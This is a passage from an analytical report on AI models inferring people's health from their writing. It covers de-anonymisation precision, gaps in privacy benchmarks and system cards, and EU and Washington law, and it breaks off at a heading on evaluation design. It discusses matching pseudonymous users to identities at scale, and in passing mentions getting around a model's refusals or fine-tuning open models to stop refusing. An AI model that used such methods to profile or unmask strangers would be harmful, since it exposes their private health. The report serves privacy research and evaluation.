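The share of people found also shrinks at each step. If 1,000 pseudonymous users have depression, a matching method with 45% recall would correctly name about 450 of them. A depression model with 28% sensitivity would then flag about 126 of those 450. The actual number flagged might be higher, because people who write a lot are probably easier to match and to diagnose.

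A wrong match also attaches one person's real illness to someone else, a harm that didn't arise in the footprint studies. The wrong person is likely to resemble the writer, perhaps by living in the same town or doing the same job, so the mistake may convince an employer.

### What carries over

Base rates matter for identity as much as for illness, because many pseudonymous users have no matching profile in the data that someone searches. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

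precision = mc / [mc + mw + (1 − m)f]

Here m is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, the method matches a share c correctly and a share w wrongly. Among the accounts without a match, it still proposes a name for a share f. Suppose c is 45% and w and f are each 0.5% (invented figures). If every account has a match, 99% of the proposed names are right. That falls to 90% if one account in ten has a match, and to 47% if one in 100 does.

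An attacker can respond by proposing fewer names. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find 9% of the true matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires the method to wrongly name someone for at most about one unmatched account in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts.

Privacy evaluations of language models must correct for chance guesses, just as studies of footprint models must. A reader model might answer "diabetes" to any message about food, so Huang and colleagues also tested messages from assistants that had no sensitive information about the user, and subtracted the rate at which the reader model named the condition anyway. Noisy labels are also a problem for both kinds of model, since a careless questionnaire answer makes the label wrong whichever model makes the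 prediction.

Accuracy still depends on the amount of text. In the film task, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. One revealing detail can be enough, but a long posting history is more likely to contain one.

It is less clear how far the poor transfer between groups carries over to language models. In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) argues that the study of Black and white Facebook users didn't give newer methods a fair test, because it used embeddings from a small model without fine-tuning it. Wang suggests a larger, fine-tuned model might find signs of depression the study missed. That is possible, but the results on dialect and diagnosis are a good reason to test each group separately instead of assuming a stronger model will solve the problem. Context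 can matter too. Lee's best model was less accurate when the prompt said the answers came from a college biology exam.

### Do language models only make an old risk cheaper?

Lermen and colleagues partly support this view. They write that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their models use, and that the main change is the cost. A pharmacist who read the Leeds post might well think of insulin. A patient stranger with a search engine could perhaps find out who was going to the bell-ringing weekend.

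But the claim, though fairly convincing when language models are compared with a human expert, is much less so when they are compared with earlier software. That software could not have used the hotel fridge as a clue, however much anyone spent on it, unless enough people in its training data had written about one. Lermen and colleagues similarly say in their conclusion that many of their attacks would previously have been impossible because the data had no fixed structure.

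For the weakest signs, the claim may even overstate what language models can do. No human reader notices that someone uses "I" slightly too often, so footprint models detected something that people couldn't. So far, language models without training examples haven't matched footprint models on these signs. When people in the Korean study described happy memories, the trained classifier predicted depression much better than GPT-4.1 did.

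Even when a language model only makes an investigation cheaper, the lower price can determine whether anyone is harmed. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to have a model search the web for a person's identity. At $4 each, searching for 10,000 forum users would cost $40,000. An investigator who needed three hours per person and charged $50 an hour would cost $1.5 million. Few employers or insurers would pay that much to learn about strangers' health, and most people who write under a pseudonym have unknowingly relied on this expense to protect them.

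## Do existing privacy tests of language models cover health inference?

Most existing privacy tests don't cover health inference. They check whether a model repeats its training data, misses identifying details or reveals a secret, so a model that is very good at inferring illness from ordinary text could pass all of them. A few tests come closer, but each leaves out health, uses invented people or measures only how a model responds to a request.

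### Where privacy research has concentrated

Mireshghallah and Li measured how much research addresses each kind of privacy problem. They collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer security. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out the 1,322 papers about privacy in modern AI systems and sort them into five categories.

| Problem | Share of papers |
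| --- | --- |
| A model reveals its training data | 48.4% |
| Whole conversations leak from the company that holds them | 43.6% |
| A model infers private attributes | 5.8% |
| A model passes on information from a conversation or document | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

The 5.8% amounts to about 77 papers in ten years, and not all of them concern text, because the category also includes working out where someone took a photo. Before 2024, most of this work tried to stop people from recovering private attributes from embeddings. The count doesn't show how many papers dealt with health.

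The exact share is uncertain. The researchers checked 50 of the sorted papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 96% of them. If 4% of all the labels were wrong, about 53 papers would be mislabeled, which is a lot compared with 77.

The count also leaves out medical and psychology journals and any paper that used only older methods such as logistic regression. Much of the research on inferring health from text falls into those groups, so the 5.8% is a poor measure of how much is known about health inference. It is better evidence that the people who design privacy tests for AI have mostly worked on other problems. The imbalance is greatest at machine-learning conferences, where the last three categories together made up 4.4% of papers, compared with 20% at language-processing conferences.

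### Repeating the training data

An extraction test prompts a model with the beginning of a document from its training data. The model fails if it reproduces the rest word for word. For a model trained on clinical notes, the prompt might be "Mrs Hale, 54, came in on 3 May complaining of".

A membership inference test checks whether an outsider can tell that a particular document was in a model's training data. A simple version measures how well the model predicts the text of Mrs Hale's note and of similar notes it wasn't trained on. If it predicts hers much better, her note was probably in the training data. Someone who already had a copy of the note and knew where the training data came from could then learn which hospital had treated her.

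Mireshghallah and Li think researchers overstate this danger for models trained on huge amounts of web text, because such models rarely repeat a passage that appeared fewer than four times. They are more concerned about fine-tuning, which often trains a model on a small set of documents many times. They cite research in which fine-tuning raised the memorisation rate from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes therefore has good reason to run both tests.

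Neither test covers health inference. A model trained on no personal details would pass both, but it could still connect the hotel fridge and the juice cartons in the Leeds post with insulin. It can learn that connection from general information about diabetes, and removing that information from the training data too would make the model useless for answering health questions.

### Finding names and numbers

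Other tests measure how well software finds details that identify a person, usually so that it can mask them. OpenAI (2026) released a tool for this in April called Privacy Filter, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. It labels every piece of a text in a single pass instead of writing an answer. It looks for eight kinds of detail, none of which is health: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

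OpenAI's example is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." A perfect filter would mask the name, address and phone number and leave everything else. The test counts how many of the details the filter found and how many of its labels were right.

The filter has no label for diagnoses, so it would leave even an outright disclosure in the text. In "My doctor diagnosed me with depression in March," a sentence from the start of this report, it might mask the month but not the diagnosis. OpenAI deliberately trained the filter to prioritize details that identify someone, and it often preserves the rest of the text.

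One of the datasets OpenAI used to test the filter contains synthetic medical consultations, but the test scores the filter only on finding the eight kinds of detail in them, not on finding the illnesses.

Masking names still gives some protection, much as a pseudonym does. But OpenAI warns users not to treat the filtered text as anonymous, and recommends further training for anyone with stricter requirements. A clinic could train the filter to mask diagnoses and drug names too. Masking the mention of the hotel fridge would be much harder, because the filter would itself have to be good at inferring health conditions from such details.

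A good score also doesn't show what a model can infer when it later reads the filtered text. GPT-4 could still locate many of the Reddit users after masking.

### Keeping a secret

Benchmarks based on contextual integrity test whether a model respects the setting in which someone shared information. One of the best known, ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2023), gives the model a secret and the circumstances in which someone shared it, then checks whether the model reveals the secret to the wrong person.

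An item in this style might say that Maya has told her flatmate Tom about her bulimia. Maya's manager later asks Tom why she skips team lunches, and the model has to write his reply. The model passes if the reply keeps the bulimia private. According to Mireshghallah and Li, GPT-4 revealed information it should have kept private 39% of the time and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time. Both models are now several generations old.

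PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, applies the same idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. For example, an agent might have access to an inbox in which a colleague mentions her chemotherapy, and have to tell a client why a project is late. The agent passes if it explains the delay without revealing her cancer.

In both of these invented items, someone has stated the illness, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Its score therefore can't show whether it would have inferred the bulimia from the skipped lunches. A model that can detect an illness from very slight clues will still pass if it doesn't reveal the illness.

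Being good at inference could even raise an agent's score on a privacy test. If the agent writes to a client that a colleague is at the hospital every second Tuesday, the client may guess that the colleague has cancer, although the agent hasn't mentioned it. To avoid this, the agent has to predict what the client will conclude.

InferPriv, the benchmark with the hotel booking for a user with diabetes, addresses this problem by counting clues as well as plain statements. It comes closer to testing health inference than ConfAIde or PrivacyLens does. But it uses the model that guesses the condition only to score the assistant that wrote the messages. That assistant also already knows about the illness, and its messages may contain different clues from the posts people write about themselves.

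### What a model associates with a name

Some audits test what a model links to a person's name. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes LMP2, a browser tool that lets people check this for themselves. Users enter their full name and choose from 50 features, including residence, eye colour and medical condition. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) explain that they picked these features from 243 properties in Wikidata, a public database, looking for ones that were relevant to most users and that people could state in one to three words.

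For each feature, the tool writes up to five versions of a short sentence, such as "Anna Novak lives in". It adds two letters and asks the model to complete the last word. One pair of letters comes from the user's true answer, and 20 pairs are random. For a user with asthma, one prompt might be "Anna Novak has as". The tool then ranks the model's answers by how often they appeared and the probability the model assigned to them.

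The model has some advantage because one pair of letters comes from the right answer. The tool also compares the results with those for a generic person, which should remove part of this advantage.

The researchers first surveyed 155 people in the European Union. Medical conditions were among the three things respondents most worried that a model might produce about them, along with their phone number and where they lived. But when 303 people used the tool, fewer than 3% chose to test medical condition. Staufer and colleagues suggest that people avoided sensitive features when they could pick harmless ones such as hair colour. The audit therefore includes health, but at most nine people tested it, which is far too few to show how often the model gets medical conditions right.

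GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features:

| Feature | GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 83% |
| Native language | 78% |
| Eye colour | 74% |
| Hair colour | 74% |
| Average across all features tested | 45% |

Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. Answering "heterosexual" for everyone would probably be about as accurate as GPT-4o was on sexual orientation. The researchers argue that the model wasn't just giving the most common answer, because it did well on blue eyes even though brown eyes are more common worldwide. But all the participants lived in the EU, where blue eyes are much more common than they are worldwide, and people with Swedish or Finnish names are even more likely to have them. Results were more accurate for participants who thought their name revealed their background (50%, compared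 with 28% for the others).

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a correct answer whether the model memorised a fact, inferred it from the name or guessed. They gave eight models the names of people who don't exist, and some models still answered confidently, for example by calling a person "ambidextrous". A similar default answer about health could attribute an illness to someone the model has no information about.

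Like the other tests, this one could fail to detect that a model is good at inferring health conditions, because it gives the model a person's name but none of their writing. If the training data didn't mention Anna Novak, the model may produce nothing accurate about her from her name, but it might still infer her asthma from a few of her posts.

SynthPAI tests inference from people's writing, but health isn't among its eight attributes. The study of invented patients talking to a chatbot did cover mental health. Researchers have also measured how well models detect depression in real people's words, mostly to find out whether a model could help with screening. Those studies don't show whether a deployed chatbot would make the same inference for an employer prying into a worker's health.

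### What laboratories test

AI companies describe the tests they run on a new model in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, is more than 200 pages long. Its table of contents includes biological weapons, hacking, child safety, suicide, political bias and the model's own welfare, but no test of whether the model can infer health, or any other private trait, from what someone has written.

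The misuse test closest to health inference covers tracking and surveillance. Another Claude model plays a user who seeks harmful help over several messages, and Anthropic reports how often the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. This category might include a user who wants to know which members of a forum are ill, but Anthropic's account of the results doesn't describe the surveillance scenarios.

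Anthropic's tests on tracking and surveillance measure whether a model is willing to help, so a model that could infer health very accurately would pass if it refused. Mythos 5.1 did worse on these tests than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported a decline. These results can't be compared with much older ones, because Anthropic had revised the surveillance scenarios to keep up with new threats by the time it released Claude Sonnet 5.

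Anthropic's mental health tests reward inference, because a model that can't recognise indirect signs of distress is likely to do badly on them. The model receives messages from a user who may be at risk of suicide and has to respond safely. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. In longer conversations, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time on its own and 94% of the time with the standard instructions that Anthropic's chatbot uses.

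These scores measure how well the model supports the user. An employer could use the same ability to identify job applicants who sound suicidal, and a high score is no evidence that the model would refuse to help.

Anthropic also uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In an item of this style, the model might be told that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old left a meeting, then asked which one has memory problems. The right answer is that there's no way to know. The benchmark is useful because stereotypes are one source of false health inferences, but a model that is good at inferring health conditions from real clues could easily pass.

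Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through their system card in order, and none of the review's headings mentions inferring personal traits. This is only weak evidence that no test for this exists, since Mowshowitz concentrated on what was new.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a different kind of check. Whenever outside users have the model use tools, OpenAI monitors it for misaligned behaviour, which roughly means acting against the intentions of the people it works for. This monitoring could easily miss a model that profiles a stranger at a user's request, because the model may be doing exactly what the user intended.

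The lack of such a test in Anthropic's table of contents doesn't show that OpenAI, Google or Meta have none. Companies may also run tests they don't publish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", so a card may omit tests that the company considers less important.

### A precedent from voice

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports a test of trait inference from voices rather than text. The model was supposed to refuse questions about traits a voice can't reveal, such as the speaker's intelligence or religion, but it could cautiously answer questions about the speaker's accent, which is audible. Appropriate responses rose from 60% for an early version to 84% for the released version.

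OpenAI's examples did not include health. The test also scored only the model's reply, so a model that could detect depression from someone's voice could have passed by declining to say so.

The rule would also work poorly for health. It allows a cautious answer when the evidence supports one, which makes sense for an accent that anyone can hear. But a well-supported inference about an illness can do more harm than a wild guess, because whoever receives it has good reason to believe it.

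### What the rules say about inferring health

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to classify people by their personal traits, for example by inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's usage policy at that time barred systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

An employer who screened job applicants for depression would presumably break OpenAI's rule. Under Anthropic's rule, the employer might try to claim the medical exception by describing the screening as a wellbeing check.

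Companies also publish principles for their models. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It also includes access to information, so Claude has to decide which matters more when someone asks about another person's health.

Anthropic tests its models against its policy, using harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.7% of them on its own, and with 99.5% in Anthropic's chatbot. Both figures are averages across many subjects, so they don't show how the model handles requests to infer someone's health.

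Testing a model also can't show what data its developer keeps. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them, and kept the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If one of those scores measured a user's risk of self-harm, the company could still have an inference about that person's health five years after deleting the conversation.

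### Which parts of health inference the tests cover

The table compares what each kind of test measures. "Response to requests" means whether the model complies with or refuses requests to infer someone's health, and "handling of health information" means whether it discloses health information it already has.

| Test | Accuracy at inferring health | Response to requests | Handling of health information |
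| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction and membership inference | No | No | Training data only |
| Identifier detection | No | No | No, only identifying details |
| ConfAIde and PrivacyLens | No | No | Yes, for facts the model was given |
| InferPriv | Only from an assistant's messages | No | Yes, including clues |
| Name-association audits | From a name, with very few people | No | Possibly, if the model memorised it |
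| SynthPAI | No, other attributes only | No | No |
| Invented patients talking to a chatbot | Yes, mainly mental health | No | No |
| Surveillance tests in system cards | No | Possibly | No |
| Mental health tests in system cards | Indirectly | No | No |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | No, only reliance on stereotypes | No | No |
| GPT-4o voice tests | No | For other traits, from voice | No |

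## Does health inference need a privacy evaluation of its own?

Testing how accurately a model infers health requires a separate evaluation, because the test needs text from people with confirmed diagnoses, and averaging the health result with results for traits such as age and location can hide it. A broader privacy evaluation could cover the other questions, such as whether a model agrees to infer a stranger's illness and whether a company stores the answer. The objections to testing are serious, but most apply to only some of these questions.

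### Inferred illness in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing especially sensitive data, including data about health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with data, including collecting and storing it.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR covers personal data from which sensitive information can be inferred. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of private interests, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that such a name is sensitive data because a reader can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* quotes the court's test, which covers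 any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

Two later rulings dealt with health more directly. According to *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the three cases, the court held in 2023 that data about visits to health-related websites can be sensitive even if the company isn't trying to learn about anyone's health and even if the conclusion drawn about a person's health is false. In 2024 it held that an online order for a non-prescription medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else.

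False inferences therefore have the same protection as true ones. If an employer recorded depression for all 250 people flagged in the table near the start of this report, the 180 wrong entries would be as sensitive as the 70 correct ones.

It's less clear how weak a clue can be and still count as health data. Baker McKenzie concludes that the probability of anyone making the deduction is irrelevant. Taken literally, that would make nearly all personal writing health data, since even the word "I" is a faint sign of depression. But in the Lithuanian and pharmacy cases, one fact pointed fairly directly to the sensitive trait, and the pharmacy ruling relied on customers probably buying medicine for themselves. A post that mentions sertraline would very likely count, but it's much less clear whether the post about the umbrella would.

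Whether Article 9 covers a text may also depend on technology. If the legal test is what someone can deduce from the text, better language models could bring more text under the article, and courts would need evidence of what the models can deduce. An evaluation of how accurately models infer health conditions could supply some of that evidence.

Some legal experts think the court has gone too far. The European Law Institute, which proposes improvements to European law, warns in *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* that a grocer could be processing health data whenever a customer orders gluten-free food. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from the privacy policy centre CIPL, argues that reading the rule too broadly diverts companies' limited resources from the risks that matter to people.

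The European Law Institute criticizes the court's approach and would restrict Article 9 in most cases to data inherently linked to a sensitive trait, such as a medical record. A holiday photo that happens to show someone on crutches would fall outside it. But Article 9 would still cover any processing whose purpose is to infer a sensitive trait or treat people differently because of one. A forum could store the Leeds post like any other, but an insurer would need a legal exception to ask a language model whether the writer had diabetes.

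### The proposal to exclude inferences

The EU came close to considering a much narrower definition of sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft limited the definition to information that "directly reveals" a trait such as health or religion.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that inferred information would lose its extra protection. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example of data showing that someone had visited a health clinic. On this reading, the extra protection would still have covered the forum user who announced her diagnosis, but not the one who only described waking at four.

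The Commission dropped the change before publishing the package, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. Anu Talus, chair of the EU's board of data protection authorities, was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal contains a new exception for developing and running AI systems. CED (2026), a paper from the Council of European Dentists, quotes a condition of this exception, which requires developers to keep any sensitive data that remains in an AI system out of its outputs and away from third parties. That rule suits a model that has memorised a patient's notes, but it is harder to apply when a model infers an illness from a new post, because there is no stored record to protect.

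None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. She mentions no new limit on what counts as sensitive.

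Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which Rudl expects in February. Tar (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that members of the Parliament presented a first draft in July. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft that would strengthen privacy protections. The court's broad reading applies for now.

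### Washington's law and what a company does with data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, defines consumer health data to include "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means" when a business uses it to link a consumer with health information (*RCW 19.373.010*).

*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), the Washington State Attorney General's Office's guide to the Act, uses shopping to explain this. A record that someone bought toilet paper isn't ordinarily health data. But according to news stories from 2012, one retailer used customers' purchases to give them a "pregnancy prediction score", and the guide says such a score is protected even though the purchases had nothing to do with health. Similarly, the purchase of a nonprescription painkiller becomes health data only if the business infers something about the buyer's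 health from it.

Washington's test therefore depends on what a company does, whereas the EU court's test depends on what someone could deduce. A forum that merely stored the Leeds post would probably not hold consumer health data under the Washington Act, but it would if it labelled the writer as diabetic. The writer could then have the label deleted, even from backups, and the forum would need permission to sell it.

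These laws offer less protection against curious individuals. Most of the Washington Act's duties apply only to businesses, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. A neighbour who pastes someone's posts into a chatbot may therefore break neither law, at least until they publish or sell the result.

### Do the AI Act's limits on biometric inference cover text?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or way of typing. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the guidelines read it together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which does. An employer could therefore break the ban by inferring sadness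 from the rhythm of a worker's typing, but not by inferring it from the words in the worker's emails.

Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Health isn't on that list, so the ban wouldn't apply to inferring an illness even if the data were biometric.

Other parts of the Act can still cover plain text, depending on how someone uses it. The Act classes AI systems that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance as high-risk, whether or not they use biometric data. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act, including a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Its announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions.

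The law in the EU and Washington State is good evidence that inferred health conditions deserve the same protection as stated ones. It's weaker evidence that health needs a separate evaluation, because Article 9 of the GDPR also covers religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. On legal grounds alone, researchers might as well build one test for all these traits.

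### What a general score can hide

A general privacy score is a poor guide to how well a model infers health conditions, because accuracy varies so much from one attribute to another. In the 2023 Reddit study, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Its results on health would be even harder to predict from the average, since GPT-4.1's AUC for depression varied from 0.58 to 0.88 depending on the text.

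Adding health to the average could make matters worse, because a model that reveals more about people's health could get a lower score for inference. Suppose a model gets 85% on each of eight attributes, and researchers add a yes-or-no question about depression, which 10% of the people have. A model that answers "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time, so its average rises to 85.6%, although it hasn't detected a single case. A model that performs like the one in the table near the start of this report detects some cases but is right only 79% of the time, so its average falls to 84.3%.

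Better measures would fix that mistake, but a model's scores on other attributes still wouldn't be a good predictor of its score on health. Larger models inferred more of the general attributes, yet GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4o at detecting depression in psychiatric patients' unfinished sentences. Testing many models on both could show whether the scores usually rise together. If they do, a separate health test would be less necessary.

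### Clinical records and uneven errors

The need for clinical ground truth is probably the best reason for a separate test. A careful reader can't confirm that a tired, lonely writer has depression in the way they can confirm that "hook turn" points to Melbourne. Labels based on online behaviour are no substitute for clinical ground truth. The AUC of the schizophrenia model trained on followers of a support organisation fell from 0.95 to 0.20 on real patients.

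People usually know whether they are pregnant or take insulin, so asking them may be enough without a clinician. Depression and psychosis need more careful assessment, and medical records miss people who never sought treatment, so an interview may be better than a diagnosis code.

Such data is expensive to collect, and collecting it creates a privacy risk of its own. In the hospital study of depression, only about a quarter of the patients researchers approached agreed to share their posts and records. An evaluator in the EU would also need explicit consent or another exception under Article 9 to process health data. The European Law Institute proposes a new exception for finding and correcting bias, with safeguards against using the data for anything else. That could help researchers compare errors between groups, but it wouldn't obviously cover a test of accuracy alone.

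Comparing groups matters because a pooled figure can hide a serious difference. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition, and a model detects half of the cases in each. It wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in one group and 15% in the other, but the pooled rate is 10%.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
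| Group A | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Group B | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| Both | 100 | 180 | 36% |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. McCalla and colleagues found that when symptoms were ambiguous, the models they tested had about six times the odds of diagnosing major depression in Black patients as in white patients.

Models make uneven errors outside health too, since they also rely on stereotypes to guess income and education. That is a reason to report results by group in any test of attribute inference. Uneven errors support a separate health test mainly because they can differ by condition. Doctors' known biases didn't predict which way the models would err on anorexia, so a check on depression can't replace one on eating disorders.

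### If the ability can't be removed, why measure it?

A language model infers diabetes from the Leeds post using the same knowledge it needs to answer questions about the illness, so a developer can't remove one ability without damaging the other. A developer whose model scores high on health inference might therefore have no way to fix the model.

But other people could use the result. A forum might decide not to publish its archive, and a hospital might stop assuming that masking names makes patients' messages safe to share. A chatbot company might delete its transcripts sooner. Low scores would also reassure people whose posts reveal little.

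The objection does rule out some uses of the score, such as requiring developers to keep it below a fixed limit. They could probably do so only by making the model worse at understanding people.

### The same inference can help or harm

Some health inferences protect the person they are about, such as when a chatbot notices signs that a user may be at risk of suicide. A test that counted every health inference as a failure would reward a model for missing those signs.

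If the woman who wakes at four asks a chatbot why she feels so low, it could reasonably tell her that early waking and withdrawal can be signs of depression, and suggest that she see a doctor. If her manager pasted the same sentences into the chatbot and asked whether she was likely to need sick leave, the same inference would violate her privacy. Only the person asking and the purpose differ, so a measure of accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

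Accurate health inference can help or harm someone depending on who asks for it, so a fair test has to include requests from people asking about themselves and from others asking about them. A model that refused to discuss symptoms with anyone would protect a woman from a manager trying to infer her condition, but would fail her when she asked for help herself.

### Open models and determined strangers

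Anyone can download an open model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing. A company can't prevent this by testing and improving its own chatbot's refusals.

The gap in ability between open and proprietary models may be small. On the Korean memories, the open model Llama 3.3 70B detected depression about as well as GPT-4o, both before and after fine-tuning. A person with enough labelled cases could therefore have done nearly as well with a free model.

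If strangers can use open models, relying on refusals is harder to justify, and measuring what models can infer is more important. People need to know how much those models reveal, and researchers can test them without any company's permission. The results would also give a rough idea of what closed models of similar strength can do.

Refusals still have some value. Many people who might look into a colleague's health out of curiosity would use whatever chatbot they already had, and some would give up if it declined. Testing large providers also matters because they hold their users' private conversations, which a stranger with an open model can't read.

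### Would a health module be enough?

A team that already tests attribute inference has most of the tools for a health test, including prompts, software and access to models. Rebuilding these would waste money. It could also lead the team to neglect religion and sexual orientation, even though they have the same legal protection.

This objection is largely right. A health module inside a general test would be enough if it used its own participants with confirmed diagnoses and reported results for each condition separately, though such a module would differ little from a separate evaluation.

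A module would be easier to build if it just added a line about health to the invented profiles in SynthPAI, but it would repeat the weakness of the study of invented patients, whose distress the researchers had scripted. It might be useful for comparing defences, but it couldn't measure how much a model would detect about real people's health.

### Would publishing scores encourage misuse?

A published score might give an employer the idea of screening applicants for depression. The danger is greatest if the score comes from revealing text, because an employer who saw the AUC of 0.88 for conversations with a mental health chatbot might expect similar accuracy from cover letters.

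The basic idea is already public, though. The retailer's pregnancy score was in the news in 2012, and researchers have published work on predicting private traits from Facebook Likes since 2013. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for such a guess with a one-sentence prompt. Accurate figures might even deter some buyers, for example by showing that only about a quarter of the people flagged by a model using Facebook data would have depression.

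Publishing detailed methods is a more serious concern than publishing scores. A tested list of the phrases that best reveal HIV or early pregnancy would save an attacker work, and evaluators can report accuracy without releasing the list.

### What a model can infer, what it does and what a company keeps

The arguments so far concern three different questions, and the Leeds post shows how they come apart.

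| Question | With the Leeds post | Who can change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the model infer? | Can it work out that the writer may take insulin? | Hardly anyone, without making the model less useful |
| What does it do, asked or unasked? | Does it tell an employer who asks, or bring up diabetes when the writer asked only about shops? | The developer, through training and instructions |
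| What does the product store or share? | Does it save "User has diabetes" or use the guess to choose ads? | The company that runs the product |

A single score can't show how accurately a model infers health conditions, how often it refuses to, and what companies do with the conversations. Suppose one model can correctly infer 60% of people's conditions but refuses 95% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it gives three correct answers. Another model never refuses but is right only 3% of the time, so it also gives three. A test that counted correct inferences would rate them equally. But anyone who found a way around the refusals could get 60 correct answers from the first model, and still only three from the second.

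The arguments about general scores and clinical ground truth most strongly support testing what a model can infer. Only these tests need medical records or interviews, so they require separate work for health. Because open models can stand in for many others, researchers could test a few strong open models in each generation instead of every product.

The law and the argument about care support tests of behaviour more strongly. Washington's Act and the European Law Institute's proposal both depend on whether someone uses data to infer health, and a behaviour test can show whether a chatbot helps them do it. Evaluators wouldn't need to know whether the person is really ill, because a model that answers an employer's question with "probably depressed" fails even if the guess is wrong. The same test could therefore include religion and sexual orientation with little extra work. It would have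 to cover each major provider, since refusals differ between them.

The third question calls for an audit of the company as well as tests of its model. The answer depends in part on retention rules, which can change quickly. As Mireshghallah and Li describe, in September 2025 Anthropic extended its retention of ordinary consumer conversations from 30 days to five years unless users opted out of training. Rating a reply with a thumbs up or down could extend that to ten years. OpenAI kept even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days, and a US court order that year required it to preserve conversations that users had deleted. A guess about someone's health could stay in a transcript that long even if the model scored well on a test of refusals.

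Responsibility also differs between these questions. The European Law Institute proposes treating an AI system's output as personal data if it can reasonably be related to a real person, even if the system wasn't trained on that person's data. Whoever requested, stored or used the output would be responsible for it. The company that provides the model would share responsibility only if the model produced such output systematically and the information didn't come from a source beyond the company's control.

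If an insurer pasted the Leeds post into a chatbot, the insurer would be responsible under this proposal, but the chatbot's provider probably wouldn't be, because the insurer supplied the clues. But if the writer asked the chatbot about hotel fridges and it saved a note that the writer had diabetes, the provider itself would be storing the inference. As Baker McKenzie notes, EU law already bars online platforms, without exception, from using sensitive data to profile people for ads. If a chatbot counts as such a platform, an auditor would need to check whether notes like that one affect the ads its users see.

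## How would a sound evaluation be built?

A sound evaluation would first test how well a model infers health conditions from real people's writing, checking its inferences against confirmed diagnoses. It would then use invented text to test what chatbots do with that ability. The first test is harder to build, because a mistake in choosing people, dating their text or removing disclosures can give a high score to a model that infers very little. None of the studies described so far takes all the steps below, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

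### Decide who is inferring, from what and why

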